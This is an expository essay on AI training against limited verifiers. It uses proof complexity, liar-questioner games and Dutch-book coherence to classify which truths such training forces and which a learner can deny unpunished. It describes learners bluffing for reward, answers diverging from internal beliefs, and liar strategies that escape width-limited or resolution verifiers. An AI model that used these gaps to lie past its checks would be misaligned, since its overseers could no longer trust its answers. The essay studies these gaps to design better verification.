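# Which True Beliefs a Restricted Verifier Can Force a Trained AI System to Hold

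## When training against a verifier forces a belief

Developers often train AI systems on tasks that a program can grade, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems. A checker runs the code or inspects the solution, and training makes answers like those that passed more likely. This method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, works best when the checker can always tell right from wrong, but the checker often can't. Tests can show that a program fails on some input, but a program that passes them may still fail on an untested one. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) call this one-sided verifiability, meaning that a rejection is strong evidence of an error, while an acceptance shows only that the checker found none.

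The same imbalance affects the more ambitious plan of training a system to tell the truth by penalising it whenever someone shows that its answers contradict each other or known facts. If the checker recognises only some kinds of contradiction, training pushes the system towards some truths but lets it deny others without penalty. Anyone who designs or assesses such training needs to know which truths fall into each group, and the general question is still open. The Alignment Project's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from an international fund for alignment work, asks for practically important problems on which checking of this kind provably cannot guarantee safety.

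### The parties

The learner is the system in training. Its belief about a question is the answer or probability it gives when asked. This is separate from its internal belief, which is what it represents internally. The verifier is the procedure that accepts or rejects a proof or argument. Designers trust it, but its powers are limited. A person or language model that does this job is usually called a judge. A prover is an untrusted party that sends arguments to the verifier. The pairing of a weak, trusted verifier with a strong, untrusted prover comes from complexity theory. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) applied it to neural networks that learn both roles.

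A challenger looks for a refutation of the learner's answers, meaning a proof that a set of answers is inconsistent, either with itself or with an anchor. An anchor is a fact that the verifier can settle without trusting the learner, such as the output of a program on one input. Some refutations need no anchor. If the learner answers that Ann is taller than Bob, Bob is taller than Cy, and Cy is taller than Ann, the three answers are jointly inconsistent. But if its only answer is "91 is prime", a refutation needs an anchor, in this case the fact that 7 × 13 = 91.

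### A worked example: 91 and 89

Suppose the learner must classify numbers as prime or composite, and the verifier accepts only a pair of whole numbers greater than 1 as evidence. The verifier multiplies the pair. If the product equals the number in question, the number is composite, and a learner that answered "prime" receives a penalty.

Suppose the learner answers that 91 is prime. The challenger sends 7 and 13, the verifier multiplies them and gets 91, and the learner is penalized. Every composite number has such a pair of factors, so every false answer of "prime" has a refutation.

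Now the learner answers that 89 is composite. This is false, but the challenger has nothing to send, because no pair multiplies to 89 and the verifier has no rule for treating the lack of a pair as evidence. A learner that answers "composite" to every question is never penalized, so it ends training with the same perfect score as a learner that is always right. A designer could require the learner to name the factors whenever it answers "composite". That would catch the false answer about 89, but it would also penalize true answers about large composite numbers whose factors the learner cannot find.

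The other remedy is to let the verifier accept a second kind of evidence. Pratt (1975), in *Every Prime Has a Succinct Certificate*, showed that primes have short proofs too. The certificate for 89 consists of the base 3 and the factorisation 88 = 2³ × 11. The verifier raises 3 to three powers and keeps only the remainder on division by 89:

- 3⁸⁸ leaves 1.
- 3⁴⁴, where 44 = 88/2, leaves 88, which is the same as −1.
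- 3⁸, where 8 = 88/11, leaves 64.

Repeated squaring shortens the calculation. When divided by 89, 3⁸ leaves a remainder of 64, so 3¹⁶ leaves 2 and 3³² leaves 4. 3⁴⁴ is 3³² × 3⁸ × 3⁴.

These remainders prove that 89 is prime. The first line shows that the powers of 3 return to 1 after 88 steps, so they repeat in a cycle whose length divides 88. If the cycle were shorter than 88, its length would divide 44 or 8, and the remainder in the second or third line would be 1. So the cycle has length 88, and the powers of 3 give 88 different remainders, none of which shares a factor with 89. There are only 88 non-zero remainders, so no number from 2 to 88 shares a factor with 89, and 89 is therefore prime.

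Once the verifier accepts such certificates, "89 is composite" also has a refutation, so the learner can no longer deny either truth without penalty, even though the learner itself has not changed.

With numbers this small a verifier could simply try every divisor. The example stands in for numbers of hundreds of digits, where trying divisors is hopeless but multiplying a pair or checking a certificate is still quick. (A fast method for deciding primality outright has existed since 2002, and a verifier that ran it would need no challenger. The example leaves it out to show what a restriction does.)

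### Four conditions, four kinds of gap

Training forces a truth if denying it always leaves a refutation that meets four conditions:

1. The verifier accepts it in principle.
2. The challenger can find it.
3. The verifier judges it correctly in practice.
4. The challenger seeks it often enough to make the denial unprofitable.

A truth that fails any of these conditions is free. The free truths make up the enforcement gap. It is useful to sort them by the condition they fail, because the remedies differ.

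A reach gap occurs when no refutation exists that the verifier would accept. "89 is prime" falls into this gap when the verifier accepts only factor pairs. Xu and colleagues give a less artificial case, in which a checker for a set of logic puzzles tested the format of an answer and whether its entries were permissible values. It could not catch a wrong answer that passed both tests. The checker caught 35% of the wrong answers from one model and 56% from a larger one. A more diligent challenger would not have helped, because only a new kind of evidence or more anchors can close a reach gap.

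In a search gap, an acceptable refutation exists but the challenger can't find it. For example, the learner might claim that the product of two secret 300-digit primes is itself prime. The verifier would accept the factors at once, but no published method finds them in a reasonable time. Widening the verifier can also help here. If n is an odd prime, 2ⁿ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 when divided by n. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves remainder 64, which proves that 91 is composite without identifying a factor. Such evidence is easy to find for large composite numbers, though some rare exceptions need a refined test. Pratt's certificates also have a search problem, because writing one requires factoring n − 1. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) base their proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that whether it holds in a given setting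 is an empirical question. The claim fails when there is a flaw that neither side can find.

A judgement gap occurs when the verifier receives a good refutation but misjudges it. Judges do this, but a program that multiplies two numbers hardly ever does. When Xu and colleagues had language models look for errors in solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, the models flagged only 9% to 13% of the wrong solutions, although 96% to 97% of the solutions they flagged were wrong. The models had to find each error as well as judge it, so the low detection rate probably reflects both a search gap and a judgement gap.

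In an incentive gap, the first three conditions hold but lying still earns more reward than honesty. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained models to say whether a Python function is correct. A model that answered "buggy" had to give an input meant to make the function fail, and it earned r if a test confirmed the failure. The answer "correct" earned b without any check. If the function is buggy and the model's input exposes the bug with probability p, the honest answer earns pr on average and bluffing with "correct" earns b, so honesty should survive when pr/b is above 1. Across seven set-ups, no run with pr/b above 1 ended with the model nearly always bluffing.

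The conditions combine in a simple sum. Let s be the share of answers that the challenger checks, f the chance that it finds a refutation of a false answer, v the chance that the verifier accepts that refutation, and e the chance that a check wrongly convicts a true answer. Let L be the penalty and g whatever the learner gains by the denial. On average the denial loses only if

s × (f × v − e) × L > g.

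Suppose the challenger checks one answer in ten, finds half of the refutations that exist (f = 0.5), and persuades the verifier with nine in ten of those it finds (v = 0.9). Suppose also that one in twenty checks of true answers ends in a wrongful conviction. Then the penalty L must be more than 25 times g. If f or v is zero, no penalty is large enough.

Designers can't find these gaps by watching the training run. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, consider a verifier that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. They prove that the complete record of training (prompts, responses, verdicts, even gradients) has the same probability distribution whether or not the accepted responses contain errors. So no monitor that uses only this record can tell the two cases apart, even with more data from the same verifier. An audit that reveals the true labels of some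 accepted responses does help, because it supplies anchors.

### Soundness, completeness and complexity classes

A verifier is sound if no prover can make it accept a false claim with more than a small probability. It is complete if some honest prover can get it to accept true claims with high probability. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) gives each property its own error rate and requires the two rates to add up to less than 1. Anil and colleagues describe the properties in terms of classifiers. In their version, the verifier can reach perfect recall (it misses no true claim) with the right prover, and it keeps perfect precision (it accepts nothing false) with any prover.

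A verifier that checks factor pairs is sound and complete for the claim "n is composite". For "n is prime", it accepts no proofs, so it is vacuously sound and as incomplete as possible. Refuting the denial of a truth amounts to proving that truth, so when the verifier accepts no proof of a truth, training against it does not force the system to believe that truth.

An unsound verifier causes a different problem, because it can leave the learner penalised for either answer. Pratt's certificate for 89 relies on 2 and 11 being prime, and the verifier has to confirm that, using further certificates if the factors are large. If it skips this step, a challenger can offer the base 4 and the "factorisation" 84 = 6 × 14 as proof that 85 is prime, and every remainder will come out as required. The learner is then penalised for correctly answering that 85 is composite. It would also be penalised for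 answering "prime", because 5 × 17 = 85.

A verifier can also make the opposite error and reject true claims that a prover has defended honestly. *Trust but Verify* (2026) attributes both errors to language models that act as verifiers near the limit of their competence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, the verifier's verdicts were close to chance. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) shows that requiring a verifier never to accept a bad proof can greatly increase the number of mistakes it makes. Suppose a verifier is learning, case by case, which of N candidate checking rules is the right one. It can keep its mistakes to about log N if it may err in both directions, but may make N − 1 in the worst case if it must never accept a bad proof. For 1,024 rules, that is about ten mistakes against 1,023. The strict verifier has to reject a proof whenever any remaining rule would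 reject it, so each time it wrongly rejects a sound proof, it may eliminate just one rule.

Complexity classes describe what a verifier could settle if the other parties had unlimited power. NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a verifier can check in polynomial time, which is time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. "Is n composite?" is in NP because a factor pair proves a "yes". coNP contains the questions for which every "no" has such a proof, and the same question is in coNP because Pratt's certificates prove that a number is prime. Pratt remarked that almost no other set was known to have short proofs of both answers but no known easy way to produce them. Most researchers believe that NP and coNP differ, and if so, there are questions on which a verifier of short proofs can force one answer but not the other.

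PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the primes below some huge number, which a machine can do by testing the numbers one at a time and remembering only the running total. They show that two debaters who play perfectly can settle any question in PSPACE before a polynomial-time judge. Assuming perfect play removes the search gap, so a result like this bears on the first condition but hardly on the second.

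### Answers and internal beliefs

The four conditions concern what the learner answers. Training penalizes answers, so a learner can give the forced answer while representing something else. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call an answer truthful if it is true and honest if it reports what the system believes. They prove that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee honesty, even if that feedback is never wrong during training. The mismatch between answer and representation can also run the other way. In some of Bottman and Oblomkov's models, the activations still separated true from false after the answers had stopped doing so.

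A learner trained against factor pairs alone might therefore compute correctly that 89 is prime and still answer "composite". With certificates added, training penalizes that answer but may leave the internal computation unchanged. The corrected answer is enough for someone who wants to know whether 89 is prime, but it is much weaker evidence about how the same learner will answer a question that no challenger could have checked.

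## Find what the verifier can refute: yes-or-no answers

When every answer is yes or no, the first of the four conditions (that an acceptable refutation exists) becomes a question about proof length. Researchers in proof complexity have studied this question since the 1970s, and their results let a designer classify many truths as forced or free before any training run.

We first write the learner's answers as formulas. Each basic question gets a variable, such as x1 or x2, that is either true or false, and compound statements combine variables with "not", "and" and "or". Answering "no" to a statement counts as affirming its negation. We then put the answers and the anchors in one list. If the learner denies a truth t, the list includes "not t", and t meets the first condition when the verifier would accept a refutation of that list.

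*The Lengths of Proofs* (Pudlák, 1998) defines a proof system as one in which a computer can check in polynomial time whether a text proves a formula, and in which exactly the tautologies (formulas true for all values of their variables) have proofs. Every such system can prove every tautology, so the systems differ only in how long the proofs are. But a real verifier can only read proofs up to some length, and a truth whose shortest proof is longer than that is as free as one with no proof. Cook and Reckhow showed in 1979 that some system has polynomial-length proofs of all tautologies exactly when NP = coNP. If NP ≠ coNP, every verifier with a polynomial limit on proof length leaves some tautologies free, whatever rules of proof it accepts.

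One short proof is enough to show that a truth meets the first condition. Showing that a truth is free is harder, because it requires ruling out every short proof. The usual method is to describe a liar who could deny the truth under questioning without getting caught.

### Cross-examining a liar

*How To Lie Without Being (Easily) Convicted and Lengths of Proofs* (Pudlák and Buss, 1995) recasts proofs as a game. *Lower Bounds for Bounded Depth Frege Proofs via Pudlák-Buss Games* (Ben-Sasson and Harsha, 2010) compares the game to a criminal trial. A liar claims to know values for the variables that make a certain tautology false, though no such values exist. A questioner asks him whether various formulas are true, one at a time, and he must answer yes or no. The jury convicts him on an immediate contradiction, which occurs when his answers for a formula and its direct parts break the definition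 of "not", "and" or "or". For example, he might answer yes to "A or B" but no to both A and B.

The jury knows nothing else about logic, so it can't yet convict a liar who says yes to A and no to "not not A". The questioner has to ask about "not A" as well, and then the jury can convict him whichever answer he gives. In training, the learner plays the liar, the challenger asks the questions and the verifier is the jury.

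The number of questions needed is proportional to the logarithm of the length of the shortest proof. Suppose the tautology has a proof of S lines in a Frege system, the ordinary textbook kind, in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules. The last line is the tautology, which the liar has denied. The questioner asks whether the lines in the first half are all true. If the liar says yes, the questioner searches the second half in the same way, and if he says no, the first half. After about log₂ S such questions, the questioner has found a line that the liar rejects although he has affirmed every line before it. If that line is an axiom, a few more questions expose a contradiction. If it follows by a rule from a few earlier lines, the questioner asks about those. The liar must then either deny a line he has already affirmed as part of a group, or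 accept the premises of a simple rule and reject its conclusion. A proof of a million lines takes about 20 questions plus a small constant.

Conversely, if r questions are always enough to catch a liar who denies a truth, the possible sequences of answers form a tree with at most 2ʳ branches, which can be converted into a proof of that truth with length exponential in r. So if a truth has only very long proofs, a liar who denies it can answer many questions from any questioner without being caught.

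This method reduces the number of questions, but each question can be enormous. For example, one might ask whether the first half-million lines are all true. *Efficient Adversaries* (Khaniki, Pich and Sokolov, 2026) gives a bound of K log s questions for a proof of size s, with each question up to K·s^K symbols long, where K depends only on the Frege system. The method therefore helps little if the judge is limited by how much they can read.

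The questions that the rules permit determine the proof system. *Prover-Adversary games for systems over (non-deterministic) branching programs* (Das and Delkos, 2025) extends this correspondence to further kinds of question. If the questioner may ask about any formula, the game matches Frege proofs. If he may ask only about formulas with a fixed number of alternations between "and" and "or", it matches constant-depth Frege, a weaker system. If he may ask only about single variables, the game concerns tree resolution, a still weaker system in which a proof must derive a line again each time it uses it. For that case, *Hardness measures and resolution lower bounds* (2013) describes a scoring rule of Pudlák and Impagliazzo, under which the shortest proof has size at least 2ᵖ if a liar can score p points against every questioner. A designer who restricts what the challenger may ask therefore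 also chooses a proof system, perhaps unintentionally.

### A chain of 1,000 statements

Suppose the learner affirms x1 and every step from "if x1 then x2" to "if x999 then x1000", but denies x1000. The direct refutation applies these 999 steps one after another.

A challenger can do much better by asking about x500. If the learner says yes, the break lies between x500 and x1000; if it says no, the break lies between x1 and x500. Each question roughly halves the gap between a statement the learner affirms and a later one it denies, so ten questions reduce the gap from 999 to 1. The learner has then affirmed some x(i) and denied x(i+1), having already affirmed the step from x(i) to x(i+1). The verifier needs to look at only those three answers. Ten yes-or-no answers allow 1,024 sequences, about the length of the direct proof, as the relation between questions and proof length would suggest.

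The questions here are also short, which is a special feature of the chain. Each x(i) summarizes everything before it, so the challenger never has to ask about a long conjunction.

Training on this refutation does not force x1000 by itself, because the learner could also escape by denying x1 or one of the steps, such as the 437th. It just can't give all 1,001 of these answers together without penalty. If x1 and the steps are anchors, only the answer about x1000 can change. Tautologies are the exception, since denying one is a contradiction whatever else the learner affirms.

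### Resolution and its width

Resolution is the proof system behind most automatic theorem provers. Each line of a proof is a clause, meaning variables and negated variables joined by "or". The step "if x1 then x2" becomes the clause "not x1 or x2". The only rule derives "C or D" from "C or x" and "D or not x". A refutation starts from the clauses on the list and ends with the empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy.

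The width of a clause is the number of variables and negated variables in it, and the width of a refutation is the width of its widest clause. Width is a natural thing to limit because a program can derive every clause it can up to width k and check whether the empty clause appears. The amount of computation grows quickly with k. With 1,000 variables, there are about 2 million clauses of width two or less, 1.3 billion of width three, and about 3 × 10²⁶ of width ten.

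*A Combinatorial Characterization of Resolution Width* (Atserias and Dalmau, 2002) uses a game to describe exactly when a liar can avoid refutation under a width limit. The questioner has a fixed number of pebbles. He can put a pebble on a variable, which forces the liar to give it a value, or lift a pebble, which erases that answer from the record. He wins when the answers still on record make one of the starting clauses false. If every starting clause has width at most r, and k is at least r, then a refutation of width k exists exactly when the questioner can win with k + 1 pebbles.

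Suppose first that no such refutation exists. The liar never lets the visible answers falsify a clause derivable within width k, and one of the two answers always lets him keep to this rule. To see why, suppose at most k pebbles are down, the questioner asks about x, and both answers would break the rule. Then there are derivable clauses "C or x" and "D or not x" such that the visible answers already falsify both C and D. Resolving the two clauses gives "C or D". All its variables are under pebbles, so its width is at most k, and it is derivable too. But the visible answers already falsify it, which contradicts the assumption that the liar has kept to his rule so far.

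If a refutation of width k exists, the questioner reads it backwards from the empty clause. At each stage his pebbles cover a clause that the liar's answers falsify. He uses the spare pebble to ask about the variable that the rule eliminated to produce that clause. Either answer falsifies one of the two premises. The questioner moves to that premise, lifts the pebbles he no longer needs, and eventually reaches a starting clause.

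The chain shows that the condition k ≥ r is necessary. Its steps are clauses of width two, so no refutation has width one. Yet a questioner with two pebbles can win by moving along the chain one link at a time, which takes about 1,000 questions. With a third pebble, the questioner can keep pebbles on both ends of an interval while asking about the middle, and so can use the ten-question method.

The liar's rule produces false answers that a width-k verifier never catches. For small k, a program can easily follow the rule by listing the derivable clauses and choosing whichever answer falsifies none of them. A limit on memory has a similar effect. Atserias and Dalmau prove that the number of clauses a verifier must keep in memory is at least the minimum width minus r. A verifier with little memory therefore can't check a refutation that needs large width, however much time it has.

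### Three pigeons and two holes

The pigeonhole principle is the standard test of a proof system: n + 1 pigeons cannot occupy n holes unless two of them share. With pigeons 1, 2 and 3 and holes A and B, let "1A" stand for "pigeon 1 is in hole A". The liar claims to have housed all three pigeons without sharing. He affirms three clauses of the form "1A or 1B" and six of the form "not 1A or not 2A". All have width two, and a questioner with three pebbles can convict him:

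1. He asks about 1A. Suppose the liar says yes. (If he says no, he has to say yes to 1B, and the same play works with the holes exchanged.)
2. He asks about 2A. The liar must say no, because hole A is full.
3. He asks about 2B. The liar must say yes, because pigeon 2 needs a hole. The questioner lifts the pebble from 2A.
4. He asks about 3A. The liar must say no, because pigeon 1 is there. The questioner lifts the pebble from 1A.
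5. He asks about 3B. A yes puts pigeon 3 in with pigeon 2, and a no leaves pigeon 3 without a hole.

With two pebbles the questioner never wins, because only one earlier answer is visible at a time, and it rules out at most one answer to the next question. For example, the liar can say yes to 1A, no to 2A, yes to 2B, no to 3B, yes to 3A and then no to 1A. Each answer is consistent with the one before it. The last answer contradicts the first, but the questioner has already lifted the pebble that marked the first.

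A transcript of his answers would have exposed the liar. If the learner must give one fixed answer to each basic question, its answers assign a value to every variable, which falsifies at least one clause of a contradictory list. Ben-Sasson and Harsha point out that, in the trial, asking about every variable and every part of the formula always exposes the liar, and the number of questions is only proportional to the formula's size. So designers should keep the learner's answers on file and hold it to them. That defence is weaker when there are too many basic questions to ask, or when the learner may decline to answer them. If a learner affirms "all the pigeons have separate holes" but claims not to know which pigeon is where, the challenger has no recorded answers about individual pigeons to check and needs a proof instead.

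### The same truth under different verifiers

For larger n, the clause "pigeon 1 is in hole 1 or hole 2 or … or hole n" already has width n, so plain width means little. In *Resolution and Pebbling Games*, Galesi and Thapen avoid this problem by also letting the questioner ask which hole a pigeon is in, and the liar must name one. They show that the liar survives any questioner with n − 2 pebbles, so 98 pebbles are not enough when there are 100 holes. He puts the pigeons under discussion in separate holes, so the questioner cannot tell his answers from true answers about n pigeons in n holes.

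Haken proved in 1985 that the length of resolution refutations of the pigeonhole clauses grows exponentially with n. Ben-Sasson and Wigderson later proved that if a list of short clauses in N variables needs width w, every refutation has length at least 2 to the power of some constant times w²/N. This theorem gives no useful bound for the pigeonhole clauses, for which Haken used a different argument, because they have about n² variables and the relevant width is about n, so the exponent stays constant.

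Constant-depth Frege does no better, and Ben-Sasson and Harsha prove this by giving the liar a strategy. He starts with no pigeons placed. For each question he places at most k more pigeons, enough to settle the answer, and since n pigeons fit into n holes, he can keep going for about n/k questions. The hard part is showing that a few pigeons are enough to settle a complicated formula. For this they use a switching lemma, a result that most formulas of small depth become simple once most of the pigeons have been placed at random.

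The resulting bound is exponential, but it becomes large only when n is enormous. For proofs of depth d, it is 2 to the power n^μ, for any μ below half of (1/5)^(d+c), where c is a constant of the system. If d + c is 4, μ is below 1/1,250, and n would need more than 1,600 digits before the bound reached a million. Later work has strengthened bounds for such systems, but knowing that proof length grows exponentially still doesn't tell a designer how long a proof for 50 pigeons must be.

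Cutting planes is a system whose lines are inequalities between whole numbers, with true counted as 1 and false as 0. It permits adding inequalities, multiplying them, and dividing with rounding. For three pigeons, the ban on sharing hole A gives

1A + 2A ≤ 1, 1A + 3A ≤ 1, 2A + 3A ≤ 1.

Adding these gives 2(1A + 2A + 3A) ≤ 3. Dividing by 2 gives 1A + 2A + 3A ≤ 1.5, and the sum is a whole number, so it is at most 1. The same holds for hole B, so the total for both holes is at most 2. But each of the three pigeons has at least one hole, so the total is at least 3, a contradiction.

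This works for any n. Once the proof has established that the first m pigeons contribute at most 1 to hole A, it adds m − 1 copies of that inequality to the m inequalities that pair pigeon m + 1 with each earlier one. This shows that m times the sum over the first m + 1 pigeons is at most 2m − 1. Dividing by m and rounding down gives a bound of 1 again. The refutation takes on the order of n³ additions, whereas resolution needs exponentially many lines. Buss found in 1987 that Frege systems also have polynomial-size refutations.

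A learner that denies the pigeonhole principle for large n incurs no penalty under a resolution verifier with a realistic length limit, but a verifier that can add inequalities and round can refute the denial with a short proof.

### A stronger system or a cheaper search

If the designer adopts the strongest proof system available, checking still takes little computation. The designer also loses little reach by accepting more kinds of proof, because strong systems can simulate weaker ones with modest growth in proof length. But the second condition becomes harder to meet, because somebody has to find the proof.

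A proof system is automatable if some algorithm always finds a proof in time polynomial in the length of the shortest one. Atserias and Müller proved in 2019 that resolution is not automatable unless P = NP, and the encyclopedia entry *Proof complexity* lists extensions of the result to several algebraic systems. *The Proof Analysis Problem for Constant-Depth Frege* (2026) concludes that proving constant-depth Frege hard to automate will need new ideas, or at least stronger formulas than the ones Atserias and Müller used.

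Contradictions among Horn clauses take little computation to find. A Horn clause has at most one variable without a "not", so Horn clauses cover plain facts, denials, and rules such as "if A and B and C, then D". Beyersdorff and Kullmann (2014) note in *Unified characterisations of resolution hardness measures* that unit propagation refutes every contradictory set of Horn clauses. Unit propagation applies each rule as soon as its conditions hold and runs in linear time. The chain is an example. If the learner's answers and the anchors are all Horn clauses, the verifier can find every contradiction itself, and there is no search gap. "Pigeon 1 is in hole A or hole B" is not a Horn clause.

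A width limit covers more cases but misses some truths with short proofs. Suppose the learner says that n candidates stand in a strict ranking and that each has another candidate below it. This is false because a finite ranking has a lowest member, and resolution can refute it with a proof of polynomial length. But Galesi and Thapen show that a liar survives a questioner with n/2 − 3 pebbles, and a search that works through clauses in order of width takes nearly exponential time. They also give another search method that finds a short refutation in polynomial time if someone supplies a suitable order for the variables. The verifier doesn't need to trust whoever supplies the order, because it checks the finished proof.

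It therefore seems reasonable for the verifier to accept a strong proof system and for the challenger to run the fast searches first, then try whatever heuristics it has. Atserias and Müller's theorem concerns the worst case, so a well-trained challenger may still find most of the refutations that matter. But the designer learns very little from a failed search for a Frege proof, whereas a failed width-3 search guarantees that no width-3 refutation exists.

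Many estimates of how long such searches must take assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that 3SAT (deciding whether clauses of width three can all be true) takes time exponential in the number of variables. In 2026, algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it, with a running time of 2^O(n log log n / √log n). *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of the old bounds survive in slightly weaker form under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, an assumption from 1990 that excludes running times of 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε above zero. For example, a bound that used to exclude 2^o(√n) for a planar version of 3SAT now excludes 2^(n^(1/2−ε)). The practical change is small, because at a million variables the factor multiplying n in the new algorithms' exponent, log log n / √log n, is about 0.97 with base-two logarithms, before the hidden constant. Atserias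 and Müller's result needs only P ≠ NP, so the refutation does not affect it.

### Which lower bounds are unconditional

The bounds on proof length in the table below assume nothing about P, NP or running times.

| Verifier accepts | Each line is | Lower bound on length | A truth that meets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | a clause | exponential | pigeonhole principle |
| Constant-depth Frege | a formula of fixed depth | exponential | pigeonhole principle |
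| Resolution over parities | an "or" of statements that a sum is odd or even | exponential | pigeonhole principle with hole numbers in binary |
| Depth-2 Frege with modular gates | a shallow formula that can count modulo a prime | superpolynomial | the inconsistency of certain random clauses |
| Cutting planes | an inequality | exponential | a graph containing k mutually linked points needs at least k colours |
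| Frege | any formula | quadratic | certain special tautologies |

Braun (2026) proved the bound for parities in the third row in *An exponential lower bound for the bit pigeonhole principle in resolution over parities*. The proof was checked in Lean, and the explicit form of the bound starts at 2³² holes. Conneryd (2026) proved the bound in the fourth row in *Random (log n)-CNF Formulas Are Hard for Depth-2 Frege with Modular Gates*. AI assisted with both results, and Conneryd credits two OpenAI models with conceiving most of the proofs. For depth three and above, Conneryd's method needs stronger inputs than anyone has for formulas of polynomial size.

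The known lower bounds for Frege systems are weak. The open-problem page *Beat Ω(n²)*, checked in August 2026, gives the quadratic bound as the best for both Frege and extended Frege, which adds abbreviations for long formulas. Buss (1995) already described the best bounds of the day as "quite easy to obtain" in *Some remarks on the lengths of propositional proofs*. Pudlák and Buss's liar, playing against questions of any form, is guaranteed only slightly more than log n rounds. So no one can name a truth and prove that a Frege verifier with a generous polynomial limit cannot force the system to accept it. But Cook and Reckhow's theorem implies that such truths exist if NP and coNP differ.

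### Whether a learner could play the liar

A lower bound shows that a successful liar exists, but following the liar's strategy might take more computation than any trained model has. Khaniki and colleagues ask when an efficient algorithm can lie successfully. Their liar fixes a method in advance, may make random choices, and must stay consistent as a questioner traces a refutation back from its last line towards its axioms.

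They construct such a liar for resolution and a pigeonhole principle with far more pigeons than holes. Its size is polynomial in the number of pigeons, and it survives any given refutation of up to exponential length with probability at least 9/10. For constant-depth Frege and n + 1 pigeons, they get a liar of subexponential size. It is still open whether Pudlák's bound for cutting planes also yields an efficient liar. So against the weaker verifiers, a learner of feasible size could deny some free truths consistently.

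With extended Frege, the result is the opposite for at least one claim. Suppose a liar claims that a circuit of size n² solves SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula can be true, on all inputs of length n. The questioner makes the liar simulate this circuit, so an efficient liar that answered consistently would in effect solve SAT efficiently. Khaniki and colleagues prove that if no small circuits solve SAT, then for every polynomial-time liar there is a refutation that catches it with probability at least 1/2 − 1/n. The refutation has length 2^O(n), which is polynomial in the size of the formula expressing the claim. It need not refute the claim itself, and a different liar may need a different refutation. So a truth with no short proof can still be hard for a learner to deny, because the learner lacks the computing power to lie consistently. The challenger would still have to find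 a refutation that catches that particular learner.

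## Find what the verifier can refute: degrees of belief

A learner that states probabilities seldom contradicts itself outright, so the verifier needs another kind of refutation. The standard one is a set of bets that the learner is certain to lose.

Suppose the learner gives a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to no rain, and will buy or sell bets at those prices. The challenger sells it two tickets for 0.60 each, one worth 1 if it rains and the other worth 1 if it stays dry. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the learner pays 1.20, collects 1, and loses 0.20 whatever the weather. If the learner had priced both tickets at 0.40, the challenger would have bought them for 0.80 and collected 1.

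A Dutch book against someone is a set of bets that are fair by that person's stated probabilities but together lose them money whatever happens. Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that, for a finite list of events, stated probabilities agree with some probability distribution exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against them. Probabilities that pass this test are called coherent.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure incoherence by the size of the sure loss. Let p(i) be the probability the learner states for event i, and let M(i,j) be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. A challenger who stakes b(i) on event i, with a negative stake for a bet against it, gains the sum of b(i) × (M(i,j) − p(i)) in outcome j. The measure is the largest gain the challenger can guarantee in every outcome when the sizes of the stakes add up to at most 1,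 and it can be found with a linear program. In the rain example, the challenger stakes a half against each ticket and gains 0.1. By a standard duality argument, the measure also equals the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest coherent ones, where distance is the largest change to any one probability. In the example, the nearest coherent probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, each 0.1 from the stated value.

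The hard part is confirming that the learner loses in every outcome, because 100 unrelated yes-or-no questions have 2¹⁰⁰ joint outcomes. Dragonevskiy (2026) notes in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* that deciding whether probabilities are coherent is NP-complete. If n stated probabilities are coherent, a weighted list of at most n + 1 outcomes reproduces them and serves as a short certificate. Unless NP = coNP, incoherence has no short certificate in general, so any verifier with a polynomial limit will leave some incoherent beliefs unpunished, just as it will fail to force belief in some tautologies.

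The verifier can save computation by checking only a few claims at a time. Dragonevskiy shows that a bettor who may combine at most k claims can guarantee a profit exactly when some permitted group of k claims has probabilities that fit no distribution over that group. For a fixed k, the verifier can run all these checks in polynomial time, but it will miss beliefs that are consistent within every group and inconsistent as a whole.

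### Three questions, three pairs

A verifier can ask the learner how likely each pair of answers to three yes-or-no questions is to differ. At least two of the three answers must be the same, so at most two pairs can differ, and coherent probabilities of differing add up to at most 2.

Suppose the learner assigns probability 1/2 to a yes on each question and probability 1 to each pair of questions having different answers. A verifier that checks only questions 1 and 2 finds nothing wrong, because the answers could be yes and no half the time, and no and yes the other half. The other two pairs pass for the same reason. Checking each pair separately therefore allows the three probabilities of differing to add up to 3.

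A better check uses the fact that a square is never negative. Write each answer as +1 for yes and −1 for no, and call the answers s1, s2 and s3. The product s1·s2 is +1 when the two answers agree and −1 when they differ. If c12 is the average of that product, the probability that the pair differs is (1 − c12)/2. When each question is 50–50, c12 is the correlation between the answers. The average of (s1 + s2 + s3)² can't be negative, and expanding it gives

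3 + 2(c12 + c13 + c23) ≥ 0.

The correlations therefore add up to at least −3/2, which means that the three probabilities add up to at most 9/4. The learner reaches that limit by giving each pair a probability of 3/4, which is a correlation of −1/2:

| | s1 | s2 | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| s2 | −1/2 | 1 | −1/2 |
| s3 | −1/2 | −1/2 | 1 |

No other square of this kind does better. For any numbers a, b and c, the matrix gives (a·s1 + b·s2 + c·s3)² an average of a² + b² + c² − ab − ac − bc. This equals half of (a − b)² + (a − c)² + (b − c)², so it is never negative. A matrix with this property is called positive semidefinite. Adding a constant inside the bracket only adds the constant's square to the average, because each answer averages 0.

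To catch these beliefs, the verifier must square a polynomial that contains products. Let S = s1·s2 + s1·s3 + s2·s3. Because each answer squared is 1, (1 + S)² equals 4(1 + S). The average of a square can't be negative, so the average of 1 + S can't be either, which lowers the limit to its true value of 2.

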